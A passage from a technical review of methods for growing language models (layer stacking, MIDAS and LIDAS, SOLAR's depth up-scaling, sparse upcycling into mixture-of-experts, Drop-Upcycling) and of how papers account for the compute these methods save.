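*Beyond Sunk Costs* explains the difference by the typical size of the weights, which in a well-trained model rises gradually from the early layers to the late ones. In the 20-layer parent, it rose from 0.0323 in the first layer to 0.0356 in the last. Stacking puts a copy of the first layer right after the last, so the size drops back to 0.0323. After 16,000 more steps, the drop had shrunk from 0.0033 to 0.0006, so some of the training went into repairing it. Interposition doesn't create this drop. The rising pattern appeared at about the same point in training as interposition's advantage, which supports the explanation, but many other things change as a model trains, and the experiment didn't separate them.

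### Growing from the middle

Gradual stacking adds a few layers at a time by copying the last ones, rather than doubling the model. In *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning* (2024), Saunshi, Miryoosefi and colleagues argue that the last layers of a transformer have a special role, so a copy of them doesn't belong in the middle. Their method, MIDAS, copies the middle block instead. If the number of blocks is even, it copies the one just before the midpoint, which is why the four-layer example repeats layers 1 and 2.

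MIDAS starts with a very shallow model and grows it repeatedly during one training run. With k stages and T steps in total, stage i lasts

T_i = T × i^α / (1^α + 2^α + … + k^α)

steps, so the deeper stages last longer. A 24-layer model that grows by four layers at a time has six stages. With α = 1, they take 1/21, 2/21 and so on up to 6/21 of the steps, and the average depth over the run is 17.3 layers.

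Among 24-layer models trained on 500 billion tokens, MIDAS with α = 2 reached a loss of 2.009, compared with 2.024 for gradual stacking and 1.996 for ordinary training. Yet MIDAS scored highest on math word problems, with 29.0% against 23.5% for ordinary training and 17.3% for gradual stacking. At 8 billion parameters, MIDAS and ordinary training had nearly equal losses (1.844 and 1.841), but MIDAS again did better on math problems, with 43.1% against 34.9%. Growing a model from the middle therefore seems to change what it is good at, as well as saving compute.

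Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, reproduced this result and proposed a small change. Their method, LIDAS, copies the layers around the exact midpoint, even if they belong to two different blocks. Their 1.7-billion-parameter models gave the following results:

| | Ordinary training | MIDAS | LIDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text | 1.96 | 1.97 | 1.96 |
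| Questions from memory | 18.6 | 18.5 | 19.1 |
| Math word problems | 13.8 | 16.1 | 18.6 |
| Reasoning primitives | 34.8 | 40.9 | 47.3 |

Reasoning primitives are simple synthetic tasks, such as copying a list of words or tracking the value of a variable. The advantage was less consistent in smaller models. At 360 million parameters, the model trained with MIDAS scored lower on the primitives than the one trained ordinarily, and the model trained with LIDAS scored only slightly higher.

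### SOLAR 10.7B and depth up-scaling

The methods above mostly grow a model during its own training. Depth up-scaling, which Kim and colleagues introduced with SOLAR 10.7B, starts from a finished one. It takes two copies of an n-layer model, removes the last m layers from one and the first m from the other, and joins them. Each copy keeps n − m layers, so the new model has

s = 2(n − m)

layers. SOLAR used n = 32 and m = 8, which gives 2 × 24 = 48. Layers 1–24 of one copy come first, followed by layers 9–32 of the other:

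| Position in SOLAR | Layer of the parent |
|---|---|
| 1–8 | 1–8 |
| 9–24 | 9–24 |
| 25–40 | 9–24 |
| 41–48 | 25–32 |

The parent's 16 middle layers therefore occur twice, and the eight at each end occur once. A single LIDAS step that adds 16 layers to a 32-layer model would produce the same layer order, but LIDAS takes many small steps during training, while Kim and colleagues took one large step after training.

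Trimming reduces the mismatch where the two copies join. Layer 9 normally receives the output of layer 8, but in SOLAR the second copy of layer 9 receives the output of layer 24, a jump of 15 layers. Stacking two complete copies would send the output of layer 32 into layer 1, a jump of 31. Kim and colleagues think the smaller mismatch explains why their model recovered quickly, but they didn't test other values of m. They chose 48 layers to fit their hardware and a target size between 7 and 13 billion parameters.

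The parent used the architecture of Llama 2 and the weights of Mistral 7B. After the join, performance fell below the parent's, and continued pre-training restored it. The paper's main text lists the data for the later fine-tuning, but not the number of tokens in the continued pre-training, which an outsider would need to calculate the additional compute with 6ND.

In late 2023, SOLAR 10.7B averaged 66.0 on the six tests of Hugging Face's public Open LLM Leaderboard. Mistral 7B scored 61.0, Qwen 14B 65.9 and Llama 2 70B 67.9. A version of SOLAR fine-tuned to follow instructions scored 74.2, ahead of the much larger Mixtral 8x7B-Instruct at 72.6. More than half of the base model's gain over Mistral 7B came from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, where the score rose from 37.8 to 55.5. The comparison did not include a Mistral 7B given the same continued training, so some of the gain may have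 come from the new data rather than the added layers. Kim and colleagues mention that someone in the open-model community concurrently scaled up a model in the same way and named it Mistral-11B-v0.1.

In *Progressive Depth Up-scaling via Optimal Transport*, Cao, Wang and Aletras (2025) expanded Llama 3.1 8B from 32 to 48 layers in several ways, trained each version on 1.5 billion tokens and averaged its scores on seven tests. They also gave the unexpanded parent the same training, which provided the missing control.

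| Method | Layers trained | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Parent, no growth | All | 66.20 |
| SOLAR's layout | All | 64.20 |
| LLaMA Pro's method | New ones only | 68.56 |
| New layers averaged from neighbors | New ones only | 68.39 |

SOLAR's layout did worse than not growing the model, but it had little time to recover, since 1.5 billion tokens is a very short run for a model of this size. The comparison also mixes the choice of layout with the choice of which layers to train. The unexpanded parent, with all its layers in training, scored lower than both methods that froze the original layers. The averaged layers in the last row did almost as well as LLaMA Pro's method, even though they don't preserve the parent's outputs and LLaMA Pro's method does. Freezing the original layers may therefore explain more of the gap than preserving the parent's outputs at the start.

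### Building new layers from their neighbors

In *LESA*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) train a small neural network to predict a new layer's weights from those of its neighbors, instead of copying an existing layer. They got the idea when they applied singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into its main directions, to the combined weights of all the layers and found regular patterns from one layer to the next. They report better results than earlier methods with less than half the compute in continued pre-training.

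Cao and colleagues average neighboring layers. Unit 500 in one layer may have a different function from unit 500 in the next, so a plain average can blend unrelated units. Their method first matches the two layers' units to minimize the total distance between their weights, a calculation known as optimal transport. It then reorders one layer's units to fit the other, averages the two layers and zeroes the output matrices, so that the grown model starts with the parent's outputs. In their comparison, it scored 68.87, LESA 68.77 and LLaMA Pro's method 68.56. The choice among these three seems to matter little, at least after such short training.

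Methods differ more on where to put new layers. Cao and colleagues put them in the upper half of the model, which also shortens the backward pass because the frozen layers below need no gradients. *Llama SLayer 8B* (2024) inserts them in the lower half, on the premise that this half matters more for adding knowledge, and removes a few of the last layers. *MIDUS* (Kim, Byun and colleagues, 2025) uses a different kind of layer, replacing the copied feed-forward blocks with blocks that look up stored vectors, which start at zero to preserve the model's function.

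### Optimizer state and learning rate after growth

Copying active layers usually makes the loss jump when the model grows, while an exact method causes no jump. In either case, the developer must decide how to handle the optimizer's running averages and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

Gong and colleagues reset Adam's averages at each stacking step and kept the learning rate unchanged. Kapl and colleagues copied each layer's averages along with its weights and used a single learning-rate schedule for the whole run. The rate rose over the first 2,000 steps, stayed constant until step 170,000, then fell until step 200,000. All growth happened before the decline, so the full-depth model had time to train at the high rate. *UpLoop* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also copies the averages and doesn't restart the schedule at growth.

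Copying the averages is risky when widening a model, because it helps identical units stay identical. This isn't a problem when adding depth, because two copies of a layer at different depths receive different versions of the residual stream and different gradients, so they start to diverge at the first step.

Developers who start from a downloaded model have a fresh optimizer, so they typically begin a new schedule with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises slowly from near zero. Adam's first averages are based on only a few batches, and small steps limit the damage from poor early estimates. *LLaMA Pro* warmed up over the first 6% of its steps, or about 950 steps. A checker can therefore look for a second warm-up in the learning-rate record, which suggests that the developer started from a finished model. Growth in the middle of a run may leave no trace in the schedule.

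### Why stacking works although it is not exact

Transformer layers are more interchangeable than one might expect, partly because they all share the residual stream. When Kapl and colleagues swapped single layers in a model that had not been grown, its performance changed little, except when they moved the layers closest to the input. A copied layer in a new position therefore receives unusual but still meaningful input.

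Gong and colleagues found that at most depths, BERT's attention heads attend mainly to neighboring words and to the special token at the start of the text. These patterns are useful anywhere in the model, and a copied head keeps them after stacking. Some copied heads lost their original function but regained it within 70,000 steps of training, and others developed new patterns. This explains why a stacked model recovers quickly, but not why models grown from the middle end up better at reasoning than models that had full depth all along.

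Research on that question has focused on looped models, which run the same block of layers several times with the same weights. Right after stacking, a model with the order 1 2 3 4 1 2 3 4 is a looped model that makes two passes through four layers, but further training can change the two copies separately. Saunshi and colleagues found that the copies are still very similar at the end of training, and suggested that grown models learn to apply a procedure repeatedly, as looped models must. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) supports this idea with looped models that showed the same pattern of better reasoning at equal loss, though it calls the reason an open question.

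Kapl and colleagues examined how the grown models use their depth. In ordinary transformers, the later layers often contribute little to the output, a weakness known as the curse of depth. On a task of tracking variables, their ordinary 24-layer model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving until the last layer. The grown models also had a repeating structure. Within each block of four middle layers, the contribution of attention rose from the first layer to the last, then started low again in the next block. Swapping whole blocks of four did much less damage to the grown models than to the ordinary one. Reversing the order of four consecutive layers did more damage than swapping, especially when the reversal crossed the border between two blocks. The order within a block evidently matters more than the order of the blocks, as one would expect from a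 procedure that repeats.

*From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, compared grown and looped models directly and found the four-layer cycle and the heavier use of late layers in both. When the group ran one of a grown model's middle blocks more than once at inference, after training was complete, accuracy on some reasoning primitives rose by up to a factor of two, although the model had never trained with loops. This is stronger evidence than the similarities alone, because it shows that a grown model can make use of repetition. However, looping lowered scores on questions answered from memory, while growth did not. A looped model with 12 distinct layers, run twice, scored 41.2% on the primitives and 15.3 on the memory questions, while an ordinary 24-layer model scored 34.6% and 18.6. Fewer distinct weights seem to leave less room for facts. The LIDAS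 model, grown to 24 separate layers, scored 48.0% on the primitives and 19.1 on the memory questions.

These findings come from models with up to 8 billion parameters that grew several times while training from scratch. They may not apply to a model like SOLAR, whose parent had finished training before its only growth step. Interposition is also hard to fit into this account, because it repeats each layer separately rather than repeating a block of layers in sequence.

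Liang and colleagues combine growth and looping in one training run. They train a model at a quarter of its final depth, stack two copies, and later triple the middle half of the result. The tripling step would turn layers 1 2 3 4 into 1 2 3 2 3 2 3 4. After about 44% of the training tokens, they begin running a middle block repeatedly with shared weights, using the compute saved in the shallow stages for the extra passes. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model averaged 27.5 on 22 tests, compared with 23.0 for an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data with the same compute. It was 91% accurate on a variable-tracking task, compared with 58% for the ordinary model, but scored slightly lower on most questions answered from memory.

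Liang and colleagues match the two compute budgets by adding up the compute of the stages, counting a looped layer each time a token passes through it. Using the 6ND formula with the final parameter count would overestimate the compute of the shallow stages by including layers that didn't exist yet, and underestimate the compute of the looped layers by counting each only once.

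## Copying feed-forward blocks into experts

Widening or deepening a dense model raises the compute per token. Upcycling instead turns the dense model into a mixture-of-experts model whose experts are copies of the original feed-forward blocks, so the parameter count can grow many times over while the compute per token rises little.

### The basic recipe

Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Upcycling*, developed the method on image classifiers and on T5, an early Google language model. Their recipe for T5 has four steps:

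1. Copy the embeddings, attention blocks, normalization steps and output layers unchanged.
2. In every second layer, replace the feed-forward block with 32 experts, each an exact copy of it.
3. Add a router with small random weights to each of these layers.
4. Continue training with the parent's batch size, picking up its learning-rate schedule where it stopped.

Copying feed-forward blocks into experts turned the 248-million-parameter T5 Base into a model with 2 billion parameters. Reusing the parent's optimizer state helped the image models but not the language models.

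The router is a matrix with one row per expert. Multiplying it by a token's vector gives each expert a score, and a softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. In the common top-k design, the k experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer's output is

y = Σ pᵢEᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts

where pᵢ is the weight of expert i and Eᵢ(x) its output.

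### When the outputs stay the same

If every expert is a copy of the parent's block F, the formula reduces to y = F(x) × Σ pᵢ. The grown model then matches its parent exactly if the weights of the chosen experts sum to one. The router's choice of experts makes no difference, as *Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains* (2026) points out.

The chosen experts' weights sum to one if the softmax covers only those experts, but to less than one if it covers every expert. In the second case, three chosen experts with weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 would return 0.6F(x) instead of the original block's output, F(x). Dividing each weight by 0.6 corrects this. An untrained router gives each of 32 experts a weight of around 1/32, so without this correction two chosen experts would together return only about a sixteenth of F(x).

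Komatsuzaki and colleagues mostly used a different design, in which each expert chooses its tokens. A token that no expert chooses skips the feed-forward step, so the match is exact only for the other tokens. Normalizing the weights to get this match gave their language models no lasting benefit. After a million more training steps, accuracy on the pre-training task was 70.7% with normalized weights and 70.8% without, and the average score on the SuperGLUE language tests was 78.8 with and 79.3 without.

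### Making the experts differ

Identical experts, like identical units, add nothing to what the parent model could compute. But the router sends them different tokens, so they receive different gradients and their weights diverge without added noise.

Experts copied from the same feed-forward block may diverge slowly. A new router distributes tokens almost at random, so the experts train on similar data. The router also has little to learn from at first. With normalized weights, the derivative of the layer's output y with respect to expert i's score is pᵢ(Eᵢ(x) − y), where pᵢ is the expert's weight and Eᵢ(x) is its output. This derivative is zero when all experts return the same output. *DeRS* (2025), a study of compressing upcycled models, found that trained experts were still extremely similar to the original feed-forward block.

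Adding noise to the copies is an obvious remedy, but Komatsuzaki and colleagues found that a little noise did almost nothing and a lot did harm. Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues (2025), in *Drop-Upcycling*, replace part of each copy instead. For each expert, their method

1. picks a random half of the block's inner units,
2. erases those units' incoming and outgoing weights, and
3. fills the gaps with random numbers that have the same mean and standard deviation as the erased weights.

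Each expert loses a different half of the parent's units. If two experts process a token, about a quarter of the parent's units remain in both, half remain in only one, and a quarter in neither, so the grown model's initial outputs differ from its parent's.

Nakamura and colleagues compared the options on models with eight experts, two of them active. The dense parent models had 152 million and 1.5 billion parameters and had trained on 1 trillion tokens. Each mixture-of-experts model then trained on 500 billion tokens. The scores are averages over 12 Japanese and English tests.

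| Starting point | 8 × 152M | 8 × 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Dense parent, no further training | 13.3 | 32.5 |
| All weights random | 16.6 | 34.5 |
| Exact copies | 17.9 | 37.4 |
| Copies with noise on half the weights | 18.6 | 39.1 |
| Copies trained separately, then merged | 18.5 | 38.6 |
| Half of each expert's units replaced | 19.7 | 40.3 |
| All expert weights random, the rest copied | 18.9 | 38.9 |

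Copying the parent's feed-forward weights exactly worked less well than discarding them and keeping the rest of the parent. This result depends on the length of training. In a shorter comparison, replacing 10% or 25% of the units worked well early on, but replacing half was ahead by the 150-billion-token mark. Branch-Train-MiX, which trains separate copies of the parent on Japanese, English and code before merging them, used 300 billion extra tokens and still did worse than Drop-Upcycling. Noise helped here, unlike in the T5 experiments, perhaps because its standard deviation was as large as that of the parent's initial random weights.

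The routing patterns may explain why exact copies fell behind. With load balancing across the whole model, the router in the larger model with exact copies always chose the same two experts, and most of the others got little or no use. Balancing each layer separately spread the tokens out but didn't improve the loss. After Drop-Upcycling, some experts specialized in Japanese, English or code under either kind of balancing.

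Random replacement also destroys some of what the parent learned, which matters more when little training follows. For that case, *SPRI* (2026) uses singular value decomposition to derive the differences between experts from the parent's own weights.

### Cutting the block into smaller experts

Many recent models have large numbers of small experts. To make these from a dense model, developers cut its feed-forward block into N slices before copying it. The block's output F(x) is the sum of its units' contributions, so it equals the sum of the slices' outputs, E₁(x) + … + E_N(x), each with a weight of one. Router weights that sum to one would shrink the output to about F(x)/N.

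Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Marco-MoE*, compensate by multiplying each slice's three weight matrices by N^(1/3). The output depends on the product of the three matrices, so it grows by a factor of about N. The correction would be exact for ReLU but is approximate for the smoother activation function in their model. It reduced loss spikes in training, though the final loss was similar without it.

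Even with the right scale, the router might choose two copies of one slice and none of another. *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts* (2024) introduced virtual groups to prevent this. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) illustrates the method with a block cut into two halves and copied once. One copy of each half gets the same router row, so the two have equal scores and the router picks them together. Every token then passes through a complete block, and the grown model initially produces the same outputs as its parent.

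### Adding experts to a model that already has them

Developers can also grow a mixture-of-experts model by duplicating some of its experts. For *InfiX-V1*, InfiX AI copied the most used experts. The model's load balancer lowers an expert's bias when that expert gets too many tokens, so the experts with the lowest biases are the most used. Each copy gets the original's weights and router row, with a little noise added to both, and the original's exact bias.

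Duplication changes the outputs if k stays fixed. Suppose a token uses experts A and B. A copy of A has nearly the same score as A, so the top two become A and its copy, and B drops out. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Recycling Pretrained Checkpoints*, avoid this by doubling both the number of experts and k. The token then uses A, B and their copies, each at half the original expert's weight, so the sum is unchanged apart from the noise. In their tests, accuracy barely changed when they enlarged the model.

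The standard deviation of their noise is 1% of the original weights' standard deviation. The noise made little difference to the loss but raised accuracy on other tests by about one percentage point, while much larger noise appeared harmful. InfiX AI gives its noise as 0.01 without saying whether this is a ratio. As an absolute value, it would be larger than the 0.006 its weights started with. InfiX AI probably means the same 1% ratio, but anyone trying to reproduce the growth step would need to know which it is.

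A third option, activated-expert expansion, raises k so that each token uses more of the existing experts. It adds no parameters. When InfiX AI tried this on a 16-billion-parameter model, the loss fell at once, with the largest gain from the first two additional experts. Adding new experts took longer to lower the loss. Because raising k changes only a number in the model's configuration, the parameter count stays the same even though every later token requires more compute.

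New experts can also start with random weights. *EMO* (Jin, Shi and colleagues, 2026) started a model with eight experts, all active, and doubled the number four times to 128 while keeping eight active. The model grew to 9.6 billion parameters, but its active parameters stayed at 1.1 billion. After 1.92 trillion tokens, its loss was 1.017, compared with 0.994 for a model that had 128 experts from the start.

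Both runs needed the same number of operations in the experts, but growing the model saved 10% of the GPU hours because a larger pool of experts needs more memory and communication between chips. In another measurement, increasing the number of experts from 8 to 128 in a model with 4 billion active parameters made each training step take 1.72 times as long. Estimating compute from chip-hours at a fixed efficiency would therefore overstate the compute of a model with many experts.

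### How total and active parameters move apart

Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, give simple formulas for models that have experts in every layer. For n layers of width d, with E full-size experts and k of them active:

- parent: 16nd²
- active parameters: (4 + 12k)nd²
- total parameters: (4 + 12E)nd²

The 4 stands for attention and the 12 for one feed-forward block. The formulas leave out the vocabulary matrices and the small router. For a parent with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of training after growth, they give:

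| Experts | Active experts | Total parameters | Active parameters | Additional compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (dense) | – | 1 billion | 1 billion | 6.0 × 10²⁰ |
| 8 | 1 | 6.25 billion | 1 billion | 6.0 × 10²⁰ |
| 8 | 2 | 6.25 billion | 1.75 billion | 1.05 × 10²¹ |
| 64 | 2 | 48.25 billion | 1.75 billion | 1.05 × 10²¹ |
| 64 | 8 | 48.25 billion | 6.25 billion | 3.75 × 10²¹ |

Going from 8 experts to 64 multiplies the parameter count by almost eight without changing the compute. The two largest models are the same size, but one takes 3.6 times as much compute to train. A published parameter total is therefore a poor guide to the compute used to train an upcycled model unless the developer also gives the active parameter count and the number of tokens.

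### Upcycling or training from scratch

Upcycling beats training from scratch over short runs, but researchers disagree about how long the lead lasts. Komatsuzaki and colleagues added about 60% to the compute already used to train T5 Base. The upcycled model scored 79.2 on SuperGLUE, compared with 77.1 for the dense model with continued training and 74.5 for a new mixture-of-experts model trained with only the additional compute. On the pre-training task, a model trained from scratch needed about 120% of the parent's compute to catch up with the upcycled model. They also grew T5 Base by repeating layers, which improved on the parent by less than upcycling did.

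*OLMoE* (2024) found a much shorter lead. Its developers upcycled a 1-billion-parameter model that had trained on 2 trillion tokens, and a model trained from scratch caught up after about 500 billion. That is 25% of the parent's tokens, which the developers describe as 25% of its compute budget. The compute share is roughly 44%, because two of the eight experts were active and, by the formulas above, each token took about 1.75 times as much compute as in the parent. The developers suggest that the well-trained parent's weights were already close to the best for a dense model, leaving less room for improvement after upcycling.

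Liew and colleagues measured this effect with dense parents of 15 million to 1 billion parameters. If the parent trained on D₁ tokens and the upcycled model on D₂, the loss at a fixed model size follows

L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + constant

Training the parent longer lowers the starting loss but shrinks the exponent on D₂, so the model improves slightly more slowly after growth. In the paper's fit for eight experts with two active, using ten times as many tokens after growth cuts the middle term by 14.6% if the parent was trained on 1 billion tokens and by 13.5% if it was trained on 1 trillion.

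For a 1-billion-parameter parent, the formula gives a break-even point of about 4 billion tokens. A parent trained on 4 billion tokens and upcycled for another 4 billion would match the loss of a mixture-of-experts model trained from scratch on 4 billion. With larger budgets, training from scratch catches up using fewer tokens than the parent was trained on. The formula is less useful for runs as long as OLMoE's, which lie outside the range of the experiments. It predicts, with OLMoE's token counts, losses of 1.90 for upcycling and 1.93 for training from scratch at 500 billion tokens, which are too close to say which is better.

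They also found that if the developer has to train the parent first, upcycling gives a higher loss than training either a dense or a mixture-of-experts model directly on the same total budget. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, reach a similar conclusion for the Allen Institute for AI's long training runs, though they think upcycling may still suit short runs from an existing checkpoint. The method is therefore most attractive to developers who don't have to train the parent themselves, and these developers often have no record of the compute used to train it.

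Drop-Upcycling extends the lead, at least over 500 billion tokens. In their largest experiment, Nakamura and colleagues turned a 3.7-billion-parameter parent into a model with 18 billion total and 5.9 billion active parameters. It scored 44.4, compared with 40.1 for the same architecture trained from scratch and 44.5 for a dense 13-billion-parameter model. They say that it needed about a quarter of the dense model's training compute, but this leaves out the parent:

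| Model | Prior compute | Additional compute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upcycled, 18 billion parameters | 2.70 × 10²² | 1.98 × 10²² | 4.68 × 10²² |
| From scratch, 18 billion parameters | – | 1.98 × 10²² | 1.98 × 10²² |
| Dense, 13 billion parameters | – | 7.43 × 10²² | 7.43 × 10²² |

With the parent's training included, the upcycled model took 63% of the dense model's compute. It took more than twice as much compute as the model trained from scratch, so comparing those two doesn't show which route is better for a developer who has to train the parent too.

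### Released models

Nakamura and colleagues published their checkpoints, data and training logs, so anyone can check these sums. Most developers disclose less. *OLMoE* lists MiniCPM and Qwen2 as upcycled models whose developers share only limited information about the process, and Wang, Ding and colleagues include the Skywork-MoE technical report among those that describe upcycling. The Qwen2 report suggests a method like Drop-Upcycling, but Nakamura and colleagues found the description too brief to tell whether the two methods were the same.

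Jiang and colleagues, at Alibaba, made both of their base models from Qwen3-0.6B-Base, using sliced experts and Drop-Upcycling. Marco-Nano-Base has 8 billion total and 0.6 billion active parameters, and Marco-Mini-Base has 17.3 billion and 0.86 billion. Training Marco-Mini-Base on 5.1 trillion tokens took about 2.6 × 10²² operations. Jiang and colleagues say that leading models such as Qwen3 trained on up to 36 trillion tokens. If Qwen3-0.6B-Base also trained on 36 trillion tokens, that took about 1.3 × 10²³ operations, five times as many as training Marco-Mini-Base, which has 29 times as many total parameters.

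## How much training compute growth saves

For a model like Marco-Mini-Base, whether growth saves compute depends on whether the total includes the compute used to train the parent. Some papers on model growth include it and others don't, and the choice is sometimes left unstated.

Let C_scratch be the compute that a model of the final size needs to reach a given loss from random weights. Two different savings are then possible:

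total saving = 1 − (prior compute + additional compute) / C_scratch

parent-free saving = 1 − additional compute / C_scratch

Suppose training from scratch takes 100 units of compute, the parent took 30, and the grown model needs another 60. The total saving is 10%, and the parent-free saving, which excludes the parent's compute, is 40%. If the parent took 50 units, growth uses 10% more compute than training from scratch, but the parent-free saving is still 40%. The total saving is the relevant figure for a developer who has to train both models, while a developer who already has the parent can use the parent-free saving.

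Two other reporting habits make results hard to compare. Many papers give a speedup instead of a saving. A speedup of 50% means training from scratch takes 1.5 times as much compute, so the saving is only a third. Others compare models after equal numbers of tokens instead of at equal loss. The schedule alone then determines the saving, and the experiment measures how much the loss worsens.

### Depth and width in early large tests

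DeepMind tried growth while developing Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. The project's report, *Scaling Language Models* (2021), calls the practice warm starting and sets a strict test for it: after 300 billion tokens, a grown model should be no worse than a model of the same size trained from scratch. A 417-million-parameter parent passed this test when the researchers made it more than three times larger. Bigger models gave mixed results:

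| Parent and grown model | Growth | Compared with training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4B to 4.6B | 1.5× depth, 1.5× width | Ahead for about the first third of training |
| 3B to 7.1B | 1.5× depth, 1.25× width | Slightly worse at the end |
| 4.5B to 9B | 2× depth | Similar result in just under 40% fewer steps |

The 40% saving counts only the grown model's training steps and leaves out the parent's compute. Training the 4.5-billion-parameter parent takes about half as much compute per token as training the grown model. If the parent had trained on 240 billion tokens, its compute would have cancelled the saving. With 300 billion, growth would have taken about 10% more compute in total than training from scratch.

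The researchers also tried other ways to fill in the new weights, including random values and very small values that nearly preserved the parent's behavior. All of these did clearly worse than training from scratch, and the trained weights showed that the model had not integrated the new values with the old structure. Training the larger model to imitate the small model's predictions early on gained little over a full run.

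*Stacking Your Transformers* made a stronger case for depth, partly because its parents were so cheap. In its main comparison, a 400-million-parameter parent trained on 10 billion tokens, grew to 1.1 billion parameters and trained on another 97.5 billion. Leaving out the vocabulary matrices, the parent was a quarter of the final size, so its 10 billion tokens cost as much as 2.5 billion in the larger model. The total therefore matched that of a model trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens. The speedups were:

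| Source of the new weights | Depth | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 49.1% | −0.7% |
| Learned mapping | 48.6% | −15.4% |
| Zeros | 46.6% | −17.9% |
| Random values | −25.7% | −13.8% |

Copying in depth gave the best result, a total saving of 33%. None of the width methods beat training from scratch. The advantage of depth held in larger runs, which again stacked four copies of a parent trained on 10 billion tokens. A 3-billion-parameter model had a speedup of 54.5% at 240 billion tokens. At 7 billion parameters, the ordinary model took 300 billion tokens to reach a loss that the grown model reached with the compute of 194 billion tokens, a total saving of 35%.

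A grown 410-million-parameter model kept its advantage over ordinary training after 750 billion tokens, or about 1,800 tokens per parameter. The researchers trained it this long to address a common worry that ordinary training eventually catches up with fast-starting methods. They fitted a logarithmic curve to the improvement and expect a substantial benefit even beyond 8 trillion tokens, though that is more than ten times the length of the experiment.

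### Growing late in a training run

A parent that grows after 10 billion tokens saves little compute directly, because almost all of the training happens at full size. The benefit has to come from faster learning after growth. Growing later is guaranteed to reduce the number of operations, but it leaves less time to train the new weights.

Yu and colleagues tested this for width with the full *SPARKLING* method. In separate runs, they doubled the width of the experts, the residual stream, or both, halfway through 200 billion tokens of training:

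| | Experts | Residual stream | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations from scratch (10²⁰) | 9.01 | 10.80 | 18.00 |
| Operations with growth (10²⁰) | 7.21 | 8.10 | 11.70 |
| Total saving at equal tokens | 20% | 25% | 35% |
| Loss from scratch | 2.3096 | 2.2795 | 2.2225 |
| Loss with growth | 2.3153 | 2.2933 | 2.2415 |
| Average test score from scratch | 59.64 | 60.46 | 60.89 |
| Average test score with growth | 60.30 | 61.13 | 62.55 |

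The savings would have been the same however well or badly the models had learned. A model that grows halfway through its tokens saves

½ × (1 − N_small / N_large)

and going from 450 million to 1.5 billion active parameters gives 35%. The informative numbers are the losses, which were slightly higher with growth in all three cases, and the test scores, which were higher too. More than half of each gain in the average score came from a single test of arithmetic. Models grown in depth also tend to do better at mathematics than their loss suggests, so this may be a more general effect of growth, but one test is thin evidence.

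Yu and colleagues also compared models at equal compute, and the grown models had lower loss. Widening the experts gave a loss 0.0163 lower than training from scratch. If they matched compute by shortening the run from scratch to the grown model's 7.21 × 10²⁰ operations, interpolating between the two runs from scratch gives a saving of about 15% at equal loss, compared with 20% at equal tokens. Growing the experts in two steps increased the loss advantage to 0.0175.

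The savings in time were similar to those in operations. Widening both parts reduced the training time by a third, from 209 hours to 140.

*Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion* pushes late growth about as far as it can go. Its parent has one transformer layer or none at all. A model with no layers is just the vocabulary matrices and a normalization step, so it can learn which tokens tend to follow which, but it can't use any earlier context. After 80% of the training steps, the model grows to its full depth in one go. For a 60-layer model with 7 billion parameters and a zero-layer parent of 0.15 billion, the average size over the run is

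0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 7 = 1.52 billion

which is 78% less than 7 billion. The final loss was within 0.2% of that of an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model trained for the same number of steps.

The parent took little compute to train and could pass on little more than its vocabulary matrices, since all the transformer layers were new and random when the model grew, but it still helped. In the paper's control, a second ordinary model trained from scratch for 120,000 steps, the same number the grown model trained for after growth, with its own full learning-rate schedule. The control used nearly as much compute as the grown model but ended with a clearly higher loss.

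The result depends heavily on the learning rate schedule. With a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually from early on, language models that grew after the halfway point did not catch up with ordinary ones. With a schedule that holds the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only at the end, a grown model needed about 30,000 steps to catch up, whether it grew after 10% or 60% of training. With the second schedule, a developer can therefore measure the catch-up time in a short trial run and delay growth until just enough steps remain before the rate falls.

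Random new layers worked well here but badly in *Scaling Language Models* and *Stacking Your Transformers*. Perhaps a parent without trained layers has no internal structure for random layers to disrupt. The experiments used OpenWebText, which is small by current standards, so the saving of nearly 80% needs testing in a run of trillions of tokens. On smaller models of up to 2 billion parameters, in the style of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, the method was three to five times as compute-efficient as ordinary training, and its advantage increased with scale.

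The paper argues that many earlier studies overstate their speedups because they plot only the grown model's training and omit the small model's. This is a real problem, but the paper wrongly lists *Stacking Your Transformers* as an example. That study does count the small model's training, which is why its loss curves for grown models start at 2.5 billion tokens.

### InfiX-V1

The largest model in this group is InfiX-V1, which InfiX AI released in November 2026. It grew in four steps to 209 billion total and 14 billion active parameters over 13.36 trillion tokens of pre-training. InfiX AI widened the model by adding experts and deepened it by stacking with trimmed ends, as in SOLAR. Interposition showed no clear benefit in a trial and would have broken the model's regular alternation between layers that attend to nearby text and layers that attend to all of it.

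*InfiX-V1* makes two claims about efficiency, and they differ in size by a wide margin. One comes from a controlled experiment. InfiX AI trained a series of mixture-of-experts models from scratch and a matching series that started shallower and grew in depth once, at the same step for every size. Both series used the same data and learning-rate schedule, and the compute of the grown models includes the part before growth. To measure the loss at several budgets, the researchers branched off short final runs in which the learning rate fell, each taking 10% of the total steps. They then fitted a curve to the best results in each series:

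- from scratch: L = 2.426 × C^(−0.0597)
- grown in depth: L = 2.394 × C^(−0.0597)

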